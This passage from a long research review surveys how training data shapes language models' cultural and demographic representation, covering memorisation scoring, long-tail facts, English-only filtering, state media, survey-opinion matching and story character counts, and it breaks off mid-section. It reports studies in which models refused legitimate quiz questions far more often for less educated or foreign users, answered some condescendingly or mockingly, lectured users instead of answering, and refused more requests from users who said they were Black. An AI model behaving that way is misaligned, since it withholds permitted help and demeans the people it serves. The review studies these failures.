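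A culture's contribution score is the share of documents mentioning biryani that link the dish to that culture. Li and colleagues calculate this score for every culture for which the model suggested biryani. They then convert each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above the average for those cultures. If a culture's z-score is at least 2.6, they call biryani memorised for that culture.

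Suppose the model suggests biryani for 12 cultures, and 10,000 documents mention it. If 4,000 link it to India, 800 to Pakistan and 100 to each of the other ten, the contribution scores are 0.40 for India, 0.08 for Pakistan and 0.01 for each of the others. India's z-score is about 3.3 and Pakistan's is 0.3, so biryani counts as memorised only for India. But if Pakistan also had 4,000 documents, both countries would have a z-score of about 2.2, and biryani wouldn't count as memorised for either.

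With the real counts, India passed. When the model suggested biryani for a Pakistani neighbour, MEMOED recorded the dish as borrowed from India, although Pakistanis eat plenty of it. The method rewards items that the corpus ties to a single culture, so it handles shared traditions badly. The threshold also leaves a gap. Among six or seven cultures, no z-score can exceed 2.5, even if one culture has all the documents. An item that the model suggested for six or seven cultures can therefore never pass. (For five or fewer, Li and colleagues use a different rule and pick the culture with the highest score.)

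By this method, the model had memorised 46% of the different foods and 26% of the different kinds of clothing for at least one culture. These figures count each item once, however often the model produced it, and are quite different from the shares of the model's actual answers.

| What the model suggested | Example | Food answers | Clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generic item, suggested for at least half of all cultures | Rice, jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
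| An item memorised for another culture | A kimono for a South Korean | 11% | 4% |
| A vaguer version of a memorised item | "Long top" for a salwar | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| An item memorised for the culture in question | Miso soup for a Japanese person | 4.1% | 0.8% |

When the model had few memorised items for a rarely mentioned culture, it mostly suggested generic items and sometimes items from better-known cultures. It had no memorised clothing items for 65 of the 110 cultures, including Yemen, where about 21% of its clothing suggestions came from other cultures. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Nearly all the generic clothing words were at least a thousand times as common in the corpus as the memorised ones, which helps explain why the model chose generic items so often.

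How often the corpus mentions a culture only partly explains the models' answers about it. About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorised items, compared with almost 30% for India and 11.5% for China, which the corpus also mentions often. The United States is one of the most frequently mentioned cultures, yet about 96% of its clothing answers were generic. Generic answers can be true, since an American neighbour probably is wearing jeans and a Yemeni neighbour may well be having rice for dinner. For some users, they may be better than a list of national costumes. An answer that puts a South Korean in a kimono is a stronger sign of missing knowledge than a generic one.

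Li and colleagues also asked 257 people, born in eight of the countries but now living in the United States, which items were typical of their culture. MEMOED's results matched their answers well for clothing (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and less well for food (0.67). This supports the links that MEMOED finds between items and cultures. It doesn't prove that the documents containing those links caused a model's answers, because the researchers never removed any of those documents from the training data.

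### How many documents a fact needs

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) removed documents from the training data after a large correlational study of trivia questions. For each question, they identified the main subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mentioned both. The counts are rough. When they read 300 of these documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

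BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data held around 10 documents relevant to the question, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000. That is a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The questions with few relevant documents don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on them.

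To test whether the relationship was causal, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then chose questions with varying numbers of relevant documents, deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents but barely changed on those with few, which the first model could seldom answer either. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training overall. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30%, would have separated the two effects. Still, less training overall would not easily explain why accuracy fell so much more on the questions that lost the most documents.

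The result is good evidence that facts mainly of interest to a small group are harder for a model to learn. It doesn't show whether such a group needs a certain amount of text or a certain share of the corpus, because within one corpus, a fact with ten times as many documents also has ten times the share. Li and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues (2024) in which models forgot facts that did not come up again soon enough during training. If so, share matters too, because adding other text lengthens the gap between mentions.

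### Larger models and web search

Larger models in the same family answered more of the rare questions, but accuracy rose slowly with size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracy of BLOOM models of different sizes and calculated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people, although their introduction gives an example of 10^15. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model they tested. The line also assumes that only size changes. Developers have since changed the data and methods too, so it is a poor guide to what current models know.

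*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later work and concludes that scaling has raised average performance, but failures on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge persist. It calls these failures "poorly characterized", so it is unclear how fast the gap is shrinking.

Letting models look things up helps much more directly. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on questions about rare facts, and the models then did better on these than on questions about common facts, as people do. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also helped most with rare facts, though it was slightly worse at finding text about rare subjects.

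Web search can only find pages that exist, however, so when few pages cover a subject, the people who wrote them have a lot of influence over the answer. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from sites run by or aligned with the Kremlin in about 70% of the 128 answers counted for each model. GDI campaigns against disinformation and chose subjects where it expected problems, so the rate for ordinary questions is likely to be far lower. But anyone who asks about a place with little coverage could be affected in the same way. A resident of a small town, for example, might get an answer based on the only two websites that mention it, whoever runs them.

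### Training with and without an English filter

A direct test of the effect on minority groups would remove a group's own writing from a corpus, retrain the model and ask members of the group to judge its answers. None of the experiments described here does all of this, but an early one, *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), comes fairly close. It used three versions of a large web collection to train models that match images with captions. The first version kept only images with English captions, as many developers did at the time. The second kept captions in all languages. The third used the same images as the second, with every caption translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion image–caption pairs, and the researchers trained three models on each version to see how much results varied by chance.

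| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five non-European languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, mostly Western objects | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a mostly Western photo | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

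The English-only model sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, confusing Tehran's Milad Tower with Toronto's CN Tower. The filter also reduced recognition of household objects more in poorer homes. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in the lowest-income homes and 62.4% in the highest-income homes, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With translated captions from all languages, the gap was 27.4 points.

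Because the researchers changed only the data, this is strong evidence that the filter caused the differences. Developers might not notice them, because anyone who tested only on ImageNet and COCO, as many did, would conclude that the filter improved the model. The benefit is modest, though, and the images alone don't account for it. On household objects, adding captions in other languages made almost no difference until the researchers translated them. Since the models were tested in English, one plausible reason is that a Turkish caption taught them little about the English name for the object in the image.

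The order of training also mattered. Models trained first on the full collection and then briefly on English-only data could match or beat the English-only models on ImageNet and COCO, while keeping an advantage on the more diverse tests. Models trained on English-only data first and the full collection later did not catch up on those tests, so at least for image models, adding filtered-out data late in training does not easily make up for leaving it out at the start.

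### Partisan and state-controlled text

The earliest experiment of this kind on language models concerns politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on one of six collections of similar size. Each collection held left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. The researchers then scored each model on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score between −10 and 10.

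Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (fairly conservative) to −3.03 (fairly liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. More text and more passes through it did not push the models to the extremes, which suggests that the original pretraining still strongly influenced them.

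Feng and colleagues also turned the RoBERTa versions into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. Left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black people, but the four partisan versions differed by only about 2 percentage points, from 88.0% to 89.9%. Right-leaning versions were not consistently better at detecting hate speech against majority groups. On hate speech against men, one was the best of the four and the other was the worst. The experiment is good evidence that added text can shift a model's views, but weaker evidence of how much users would notice, because RoBERTa does not write answers. The researchers measured its opinions by having it fill in a blank with words such as "agree" or "oppose".

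A government can supply far more text than a partisan website. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used six linked studies to examine whether state control of the media affects models through their training data. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, research of this kind found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual corpora, and models became more favourable to the Chinese government after further pretraining on it. Waight and colleagues also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and the Chinese answers were more positive about China's leaders and institutions.

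The two kinds of evidence support each other, but neither is complete. The training experiment shows that state media can have this effect. The language comparison shows a difference in products that people use, but that difference could also come from what ordinary Chinese speakers write, and the companies' corpora are not public. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extends the search for state media to corpora in 114 languages. The risk is probably greatest in small languages such as Uyghur, where state media supply a sizable share of the text. Adding more of that text would raise the coverage ratio for Uyghur without making a model better at reflecting what Uyghurs think.

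### Adding cultural data late in training

Pretraining a large model from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, so many recent experiments train a finished model on more data, with mixed results. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared models adapted to Indian languages with the models they were built from. The models generally answered questions about American culture more accurately than questions about Indian culture, by 16.1 percentage points under ordinary prompts, and adaptation did not reliably narrow the gap. One adapted model, Airavata, lost 5.6% on questions about India. The most accurate adapted model, sarvam-m, did worse than its starting model on questions about both countries. Prompts that mentioned the user's background or used another language narrowed the gap to about 14 points, but they also lowered accuracy on both sets of questions.

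These are finished products, and their developers may have changed much more than the language of the data, so the comparison is weaker than a controlled experiment. But text in an Indian language does not necessarily describe life in India, and the result fits Sahu and colleagues' experiment, in which cultural tags also did not improve a model's knowledge of everyday facts.

*The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models* (2026) examines which data in a language is worth adding, using LLaMA, Mistral and DeepSeek models trained on subsets of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data. The subsets in each comparison were the same size, so any difference in results came from which examples they contained. Choosing examples by measurable features of the text could produce better scores on cultural tests than choosing at random. However, the useful features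 differed between languages and between models, so a developer could not safely assume that a selection method that worked for Japanese would also work for Arabic. The Chinese results were weaker, partly because the subsets were smaller.

Changing the preference data is another option. *CARE* (2025) compares three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: the original, one trained further on general preference data, and one trained further on people's preferences between answers to cultural questions. The cultural version scored about the same as the original on tests of general ability, which removes one practical objection to collecting such data. Across the models tested, questions about customs found in only part of a country were the hardest, and most models did best on questions about whole continents or the world. Data labelled "Chinese" or "Arabic" could therefore still leave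 out minorities within those groups.

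## Comparing model answers with opinion surveys and population figures

Anyone can put questions to a finished model and compare its answers with opinion surveys, which record what many groups of people think, or with censuses, which record how many people belong to each group. This works even for commercial models whose training data is secret, whereas tracing an answer to its source requires a public corpus. The comparison doesn't explain why a model answers as it does.

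### Scoring a model against a survey

Researchers give the model a multiple-choice survey question and work out how likely it is to pick each answer, either by asking many times or by reading the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D". They then compare this distribution with the answers of each group of respondents.

The best-known score comes from OpinionQA, a test introduced by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* For a question with N answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the score is

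1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving everyone by one answer gives a distance of 1. The overall score is the average across questions, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while the model always gives the second. To match the model, the 40% and the 20% would have to move one step, and the 10% two steps. W is therefore 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73.

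A model that picked answers at random would score 0.83 on the same question, because its answers would be spread out as people's are. A high score can therefore mean that a model's answers resemble a group's or merely that they show no consistent preference.

### Sixty groups of Americans

Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now very old, with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Every group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were, and most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

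The pretrained models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberals and of people who were well off, well educated and less religious. (In *Olmo 3*, by contrast, Ceron and colleagues found the political leanings already in place after pretraining.) No model closely matched the answers of people over 65, widowed people, Mormons or frequent churchgoers. This may be partly because of who rated the models' answers. OpenAI reported that almost none of the raters for an earlier model were over 65, but who rated these models is not public.

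The scores below compare a pretrained OpenAI model with a later post-trained one.

| Group | davinci (pretrained) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |

The later model matches the opinions of poor and conservative people worst, but it matches everyone's opinions less well than the earlier model does. It typically puts more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, and no group of people agrees that much. It therefore also represents liberals who disagree with most other liberals poorly.

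The model ada, one of the smallest tested, scored best for every income and ideological group, probably because its answers were spread out rather than because it captured anyone's views. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites later research in which correcting for the order and labels of the answers moved models' choices towards equal probabilities.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried steering the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, put it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Even these gains are overstated, because the researchers kept whichever wording worked best on each question, which a user can't know in advance.

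### Opinions by country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the same for countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They ran it on one Anthropic model, whose training text was mostly English and whose preference data came mainly from North Americans. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.

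The model's answers were closest to those of Americans but still differed considerably from them. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond. With that prompt, it gave "morally acceptable", the choice of 42% of Russians, a probability of only 0.5%, so naming Russia made its answers a worse match for Russians with liberal views.

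Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. More recently, *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt, but that the difference between two languages can shrink or reverse from one topic to the next. A model's country of origin is also a poor predictor of whose answers it imitates best. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that none of the three models did best at imitating people from the country it came from, and that Google's Gemma 3 did slightly better with Chinese people than with Americans.

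### American opinions on climate change

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, tested combinations of traits. They gave six models, including GPT-5, descriptions of 978 real respondents to a December 2024 survey. Each description listed the person's age, race, gender, education, income, politics, region and whether they were religious. The models answered 20 questions about climate change as that person.

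The models' answers varied 27.9% less than the respondents' did. The models overstated concern about the climate in groups that had little of it and understated it in groups that had a lot. Part of this is due to the study's design. The researchers asked each question once per person and set the temperature to 0 for most models, so people with identical descriptions would get identical answers. If 60% of the people who fit a description are worried, the best single guess for each of them is "worried", which makes the whole group appear worried.

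The design does not explain an error the models made about gender. White and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same group, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models portrayed women as more concerned than men in all three groups. Checking only gender or only race would not have revealed this error.

The error is small. The models overestimated Black women's concern relative to Black men's by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The study also reports that they underestimated the concern of very conservative Black men by 19 points. But only 105 respondents were Black, and 9% of the whole sample was very conservative. If that share also held for Black respondents, the 19-point figure is based on about five men.

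### Newer models

Current models do fairly well when they estimate figures for a group instead of role-playing its members. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) looked at 382 cases where a group's survey answers differed from the national figure by more than chance would explain. When Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 gave an estimate that differed from the national figure, the difference was in the right direction 87–88% of the time. But in 14–20% of cases they repeated the national figure.

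Models still do badly when they role-play people. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 97–100% of the Americans played by GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer on three of five questions. In a larger test with 640 invented people, none of six models got the direction right for even half of 110 demographic differences. The studies of estimating and role-play used different questions and populations, so they don't prove that estimating works better, but the gap between their results is large. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a person's entire demographic description changed a model's answers by less than 2% of the answers' error. Descriptions of race had the least reliable effect.

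*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models' answers with the European Social Survey and found that they matched best in Scandinavia and central Europe and worst in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider than the gap between groups on any single social trait the study examined. Some of the difference between countries may reflect how people use rating scales. Claude Opus 4.7 and a Mistral model tended to choose the midpoint, which would make them look closer to any population that avoids extreme answers.

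### What survey answers can predict

A survey score is useful only if it predicts what users will see, and users rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would apply to ordinary conversation. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites research by Röttger and colleagues (2024) in which the options models chose when forced to pick one could differ from what they wrote when free to answer in their own words. Durmus and colleagues' model, for example, chose "depends on the situation" for the question about unmarried sex, then added that it had no personal beliefs on such issues. A user who raised the subject in conversation might see only a polite refusal to take sides.

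Small technical choices also change the results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries. The model could look more or less similar to people than it was, depending on whether it reasoned before answering and whether the study used its most likely answer or a sample of answers. Two common measures of distance agreed only weakly with each other. *Probable but Not Valid* cites work in which rewordings that made no difference to people changed models' answers.

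Some scales have a problem that better prompts can't fix. Many studies use a questionnaire based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored national cultures on dimensions such as individualism. According to *Calibrated to Whom?*, the formula for each dimension includes a constant that the researcher chooses. A researcher could therefore add 20 to a model's score and move it from one country's position to another's, even though the model's answers stayed the same.

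Averages can hide further errors. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that models chose the ends of rating scales 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. If half a group answers 1 and the other half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the group's average but nobody's actual answer.

A model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still describe people who don't exist. Suppose half a country wants higher taxes and more immigration, and the other half wants neither. A model that flips a coin for each question would correctly get 50% on both, but half its simulated citizens would want one without the other, which no real citizen does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of error with 193 questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives.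 Versions of the model trained on each group's Reddit posts came closer to people's answers on individual questions than a model told which group to imitate. The second method was slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, but neither came close to the real pattern.

### Counting characters in stories

Researchers can avoid multiple-choice questions by asking models for stories and counting who appears in them. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from five 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. None of the prompts mentioned race. Half were neutral, such as one about an American student who excels in science, and the other half gave one character power over another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

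The researchers inferred race from first names, mostly using the voter records of 27 million people in Florida. About 75% of Sarahs in these records are White, so each character named Sarah counted as 0.75 of a White character, and the remaining 0.25 was divided among other groups. They then calculated a coverage ratio for each group, using its share of the characters instead of its share of a corpus.

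In neutral stories, the typical ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34, depending on the setting. For other groups, it ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in stories about work. The 0.66 is misleading because the stories contained hardly any names with more than a 24% chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander. Nearly all of it must come from adding up the small chances that characters with common names are Pacific Islanders.

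The counts for individual names are easier to interpret. These are for the stories set in schools.

| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

The struggling student was named Maria in about 18% of the 75,000 mentoring stories. Only 5,000 of the stories were about foreign languages, one of the 15 school subjects, so Spanish lessons can't explain most of the Marias. A reader who counted only how often Latin American names appeared might conclude that the models favoured them.

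In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched the same stories for characters from other countries. In the stories with unequal roles, they found 145 references to such characters in the powerful role and 8,919 in the less powerful role, 61.5 times as many. Of those in the powerful role, 42% were Italian, and all but two of the stories with these Italian characters were about teaching someone to cook Italian food. More than half of the characters from a cluster of countries that included Guatemala, Haiti and Kenya were patients of an American doctor.

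The ratio of 61.5 overstates the models' bias, because the prompts specified that the powerful character was American. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which GPT-4.1 Nano wrote 292,500 stories whose powerful character came from one of 195 countries. Only 172 stories gave another character a foreign nationality, always in the weaker role. This happened in 21 of the 1,500 stories about powerful Americans (1.4%) and 151 of the 291,000 others (0.05%). Foreigners in need of help were therefore more common in stories about Americans, although they were uncommon there too.

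The researchers concluded that changing the model made little difference, because the rate in the older stories was 1.8%. But that figure includes stories from neutral prompts, which the second study did not use. Among older stories with unequal roles, the rate was about 3.6%, so the newer model may have introduced needy foreigners less than half as often.

### Caste and religion in Indian stories

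For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. In half the prompts, they asked it to mention caste where relevant. They sent some prompts on their own and others with the model's earlier stories and a request for "another" or "a different" one. They then labelled the stories by hand and compared the results with official population figures.

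The stories overrepresented India's General castes, the official category for people outside the groups that the government classes as disadvantaged. When each prompt started a new conversation, the General castes' share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 34 to 54 percentage points, depending on the state. For death stories, the excess was 23 to 57 points. Hindus were also overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

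Asking for a different story had mixed results. In Rajasthan and Odisha it sometimes left the General castes underrepresented, but in Uttar Pradesh they remained well ahead. It did little to reduce the dominance of Hindus in three of the four states. The added variety was also often poor. In Odisha, 18.2% of the caste names were invented, and stories about tribal people tended to call them "tribal" without naming a tribe.

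Seth and colleagues suggest that the model is "winner-take-all", so that even a slight majority in the training data becomes almost total in the output. Their main evidence is that Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population, nearly disappeared from the stories, although plenty of text about them exists. Sampling at a low temperature and training on people's choices can both exaggerate a majority in this way, but the study doesn't establish that this happened here. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the training data concerned Muslim or lower-caste families, and Hindus are much more than a slight majority in India. If 97% of the relevant text was about Hindu rituals, a model that wrote about almost nothing else would be matching the proportions in its data. A proper test would need a model whose training data is public.

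By contrast, marriages between castes were much more common in the stories than in real life. Seth and colleagues found that the rates were close to those expected if the bride's and groom's castes were chosen separately at random. With two castes of equal size, for example, half of all marriages would be mixed. A story generator could therefore get every caste's share of the population exactly right and still misrepresent how often people marry outside their caste.

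### Familiar plots with local names

Head counts also don't measure whether stories resemble their characters' lives. Every nationality could get its exact share of stories without any of the plots being drawn from its own country. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone reconnects with a small community by settling a minor conflict. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) likewise found that models adapt stories to a country by inserting cultural markers into a shared template.

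*Which India Survives Translation?* also reports on the TALES project, in which 108 people from 71 regions of India checked 540 model-written stories in their own languages. They found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, and more errors in those for smaller languages and less prominent regions. The models could often answer direct questions about the same facts, so they had learned the facts but did not use them reliably when writing. More training text might therefore help less here than it would with facts the models never learned.

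### Conflicting conclusions

These disagreements are typical of the field. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers that appeared before December 2024. They judged that 29% found models representative of the people studied, 34% found them partly representative, 32% found them unrepresentative, and 5% reached no conclusion. Some papers with opposing conclusions had studied the same population with similar methods. The share of positive conclusions depended heavily on how clearly papers defined their populations.

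| Population studied | Papers | Found models representative |
|---|---|---|
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied | 34 | 14% |
| Other named populations | 39 | 23% |
| The whole world | 9 | 11% |
| Not defined | 75 | 45% |

By these figures, more than half the positive conclusions came from papers that never specified whom the model was supposed to represent. Many of these papers tested a way to reduce bias, and Sen and colleagues counted them as positive if the method worked. A method can reduce bias without making the model representative, so even 29% may be too high.

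Positive papers also looked less closely at small groups. 30% of them reported only an overall result, compared with 10% of negative papers. An overall result can easily hide poor accuracy for a small group. A model that predicts the opinions of 95% of people with 80% accuracy and those of the other 5% with 40% accuracy still has an overall accuracy of 78%. Among papers that found models representative by race, 47% did not list the racial groups they had tested, compared with 9% of those that found them unrepresentative. Only 22% of all the papers included any gender other than male and female.

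### Whether matching the population is the right target

All these comparisons use a population figure as the standard, but the researchers disagree about whether a model should match it. Matching it is easiest to justify when a model stands in for the public. Kim and colleagues report that at least seven US federal agencies use AI tools to analyse public comments, and some researchers use simulated respondents in place of real ones. An official who relies on such a tool needs it to show how many people hold each view, including views the official dislikes.

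Population figures also give critics and developers a definite standard to check against. Without them, a complaint that a group appears too rarely is hard to prove or refute. Seth and colleagues argue that minority groups should appear even when users don't ask for them. Anyone can request a story about a Muslim wedding, but a child who never makes such a request would otherwise see only the majority.

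But Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating their score as a goal. Matching public opinion exactly would mean reproducing the public's prejudices, and no single set of answers can match groups that disagree. Some survey questions also have better and worse answers. One asked when global warming will start to harm people in the United States, and a model that matched the public would give some users an answer that the evidence contradicts.

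Developers also have to choose which population a model's answers should reflect. A story in English could reflect the United States, all English speakers or the world, and each has a different share of Hindus. If developers don't choose deliberately, the model will still have a default. *Location Not Found* (2026) found that models often assume the United States when a question doesn't name a country, and rarely mention the assumption.

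Even an accurate population figure can be a poor guide for fiction. Marriages between castes are rare in India partly because many families forbid them, and a writer might reasonably want to show more of them. Proportional representation would also put a group that makes up 0.5% of the population in only one story in 200. But adding characters from a group can do harm if they are all struggling students. *More of the Same* (2026), which studied gender in biographies written by models, warns that increasing a group's presence may also spread stereotypes about it.

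On balance, a simulated survey should match the population, including in which opinions the same people tend to hold. For stories written without further instructions, comparing the characters with the population is a useful way to see who is missing, provided that someone also checks the roles the characters are given. Matching the population is a poor target for advice to one person, who, like the poets asking for feedback, wants a reply that suits their own taste.

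## Experiments that change the user and keep the request the same

It is hard to tell whether some people get worse advice than others, because different people ask different things. If Kenyan farmers get worse answers than Boston accountants, the farmers may just be asking harder questions. Researchers therefore use a paired design, in which they send the same request twice and change only the apparent user, for example by adding a sentence about the user's schooling, rewriting the request in a dialect or translating it. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change must have caused the difference.

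Suppose a model answers two versions of each of 1,000 questions. It gets 700 right in both versions, 200 wrong in both, 60 right only in the first, and 40 right only in the second. Its accuracy is 76% on the first version and 74% on the second, but only the 100 questions with different results can show whether the change mattered. If the change had no effect, those 100 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

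Average accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared models on 433 questions in Persian and English. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy in the two languages differed by no more than 5 percentage points. But each model in the study got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Some of these answers would probably have changed even if the researchers had asked twice in English, since a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next.

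### Quiz questions with a biography attached

The best-known experiment on stated identity, now old, is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). It put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

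On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when the question came with no biography. On the science questions, Claude did clearly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's losses were small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. A user's country mattered less than their education. Among highly educated users, only Claude's accuracy varied by country. It was lower for Iranians, but higher for Chinese users and American men, than with no biography.

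Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of those with no biography. Refusals counted as incorrect, so the extra refusals alone could have lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points. Claude often answered the same questions correctly for other users. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.74% of those to less educated users condescending or mocking. In some, Claude imitated broken English, and in one it wrote that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

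GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than other users. The three developers probably trained on much of the same public web text, so Claude's refusals more likely came from post-training than from the corpus. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught Claude to say nothing rather than risk misleading someone. They suggest that the wrong answers arose because raters who know little about a subject tend to reward answers that match what they already believe.

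A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these may be caricatures. Few people also introduce themselves before asking a science question, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations can now have much of the same information.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) tested three Claude models (Sonnet 3, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5) and found them less accurate for users with a basic reading level than for advanced readers. The models also sometimes lectured users instead of answering. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, and found that they refused more requests when users said they were Black. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models give worse answers to people who mention a lack of schooling.

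### Websites for older men and young women

Many requests, unlike quiz questions, have no single right answer and leave choices to the model. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to build 800 websites, half of them personal pages and half online shops. Only the user's name and age changed. The 20 invented users were young or older men and women, with names common in the US when they were born. Each request began a new chat, so the models had no other information about the user.

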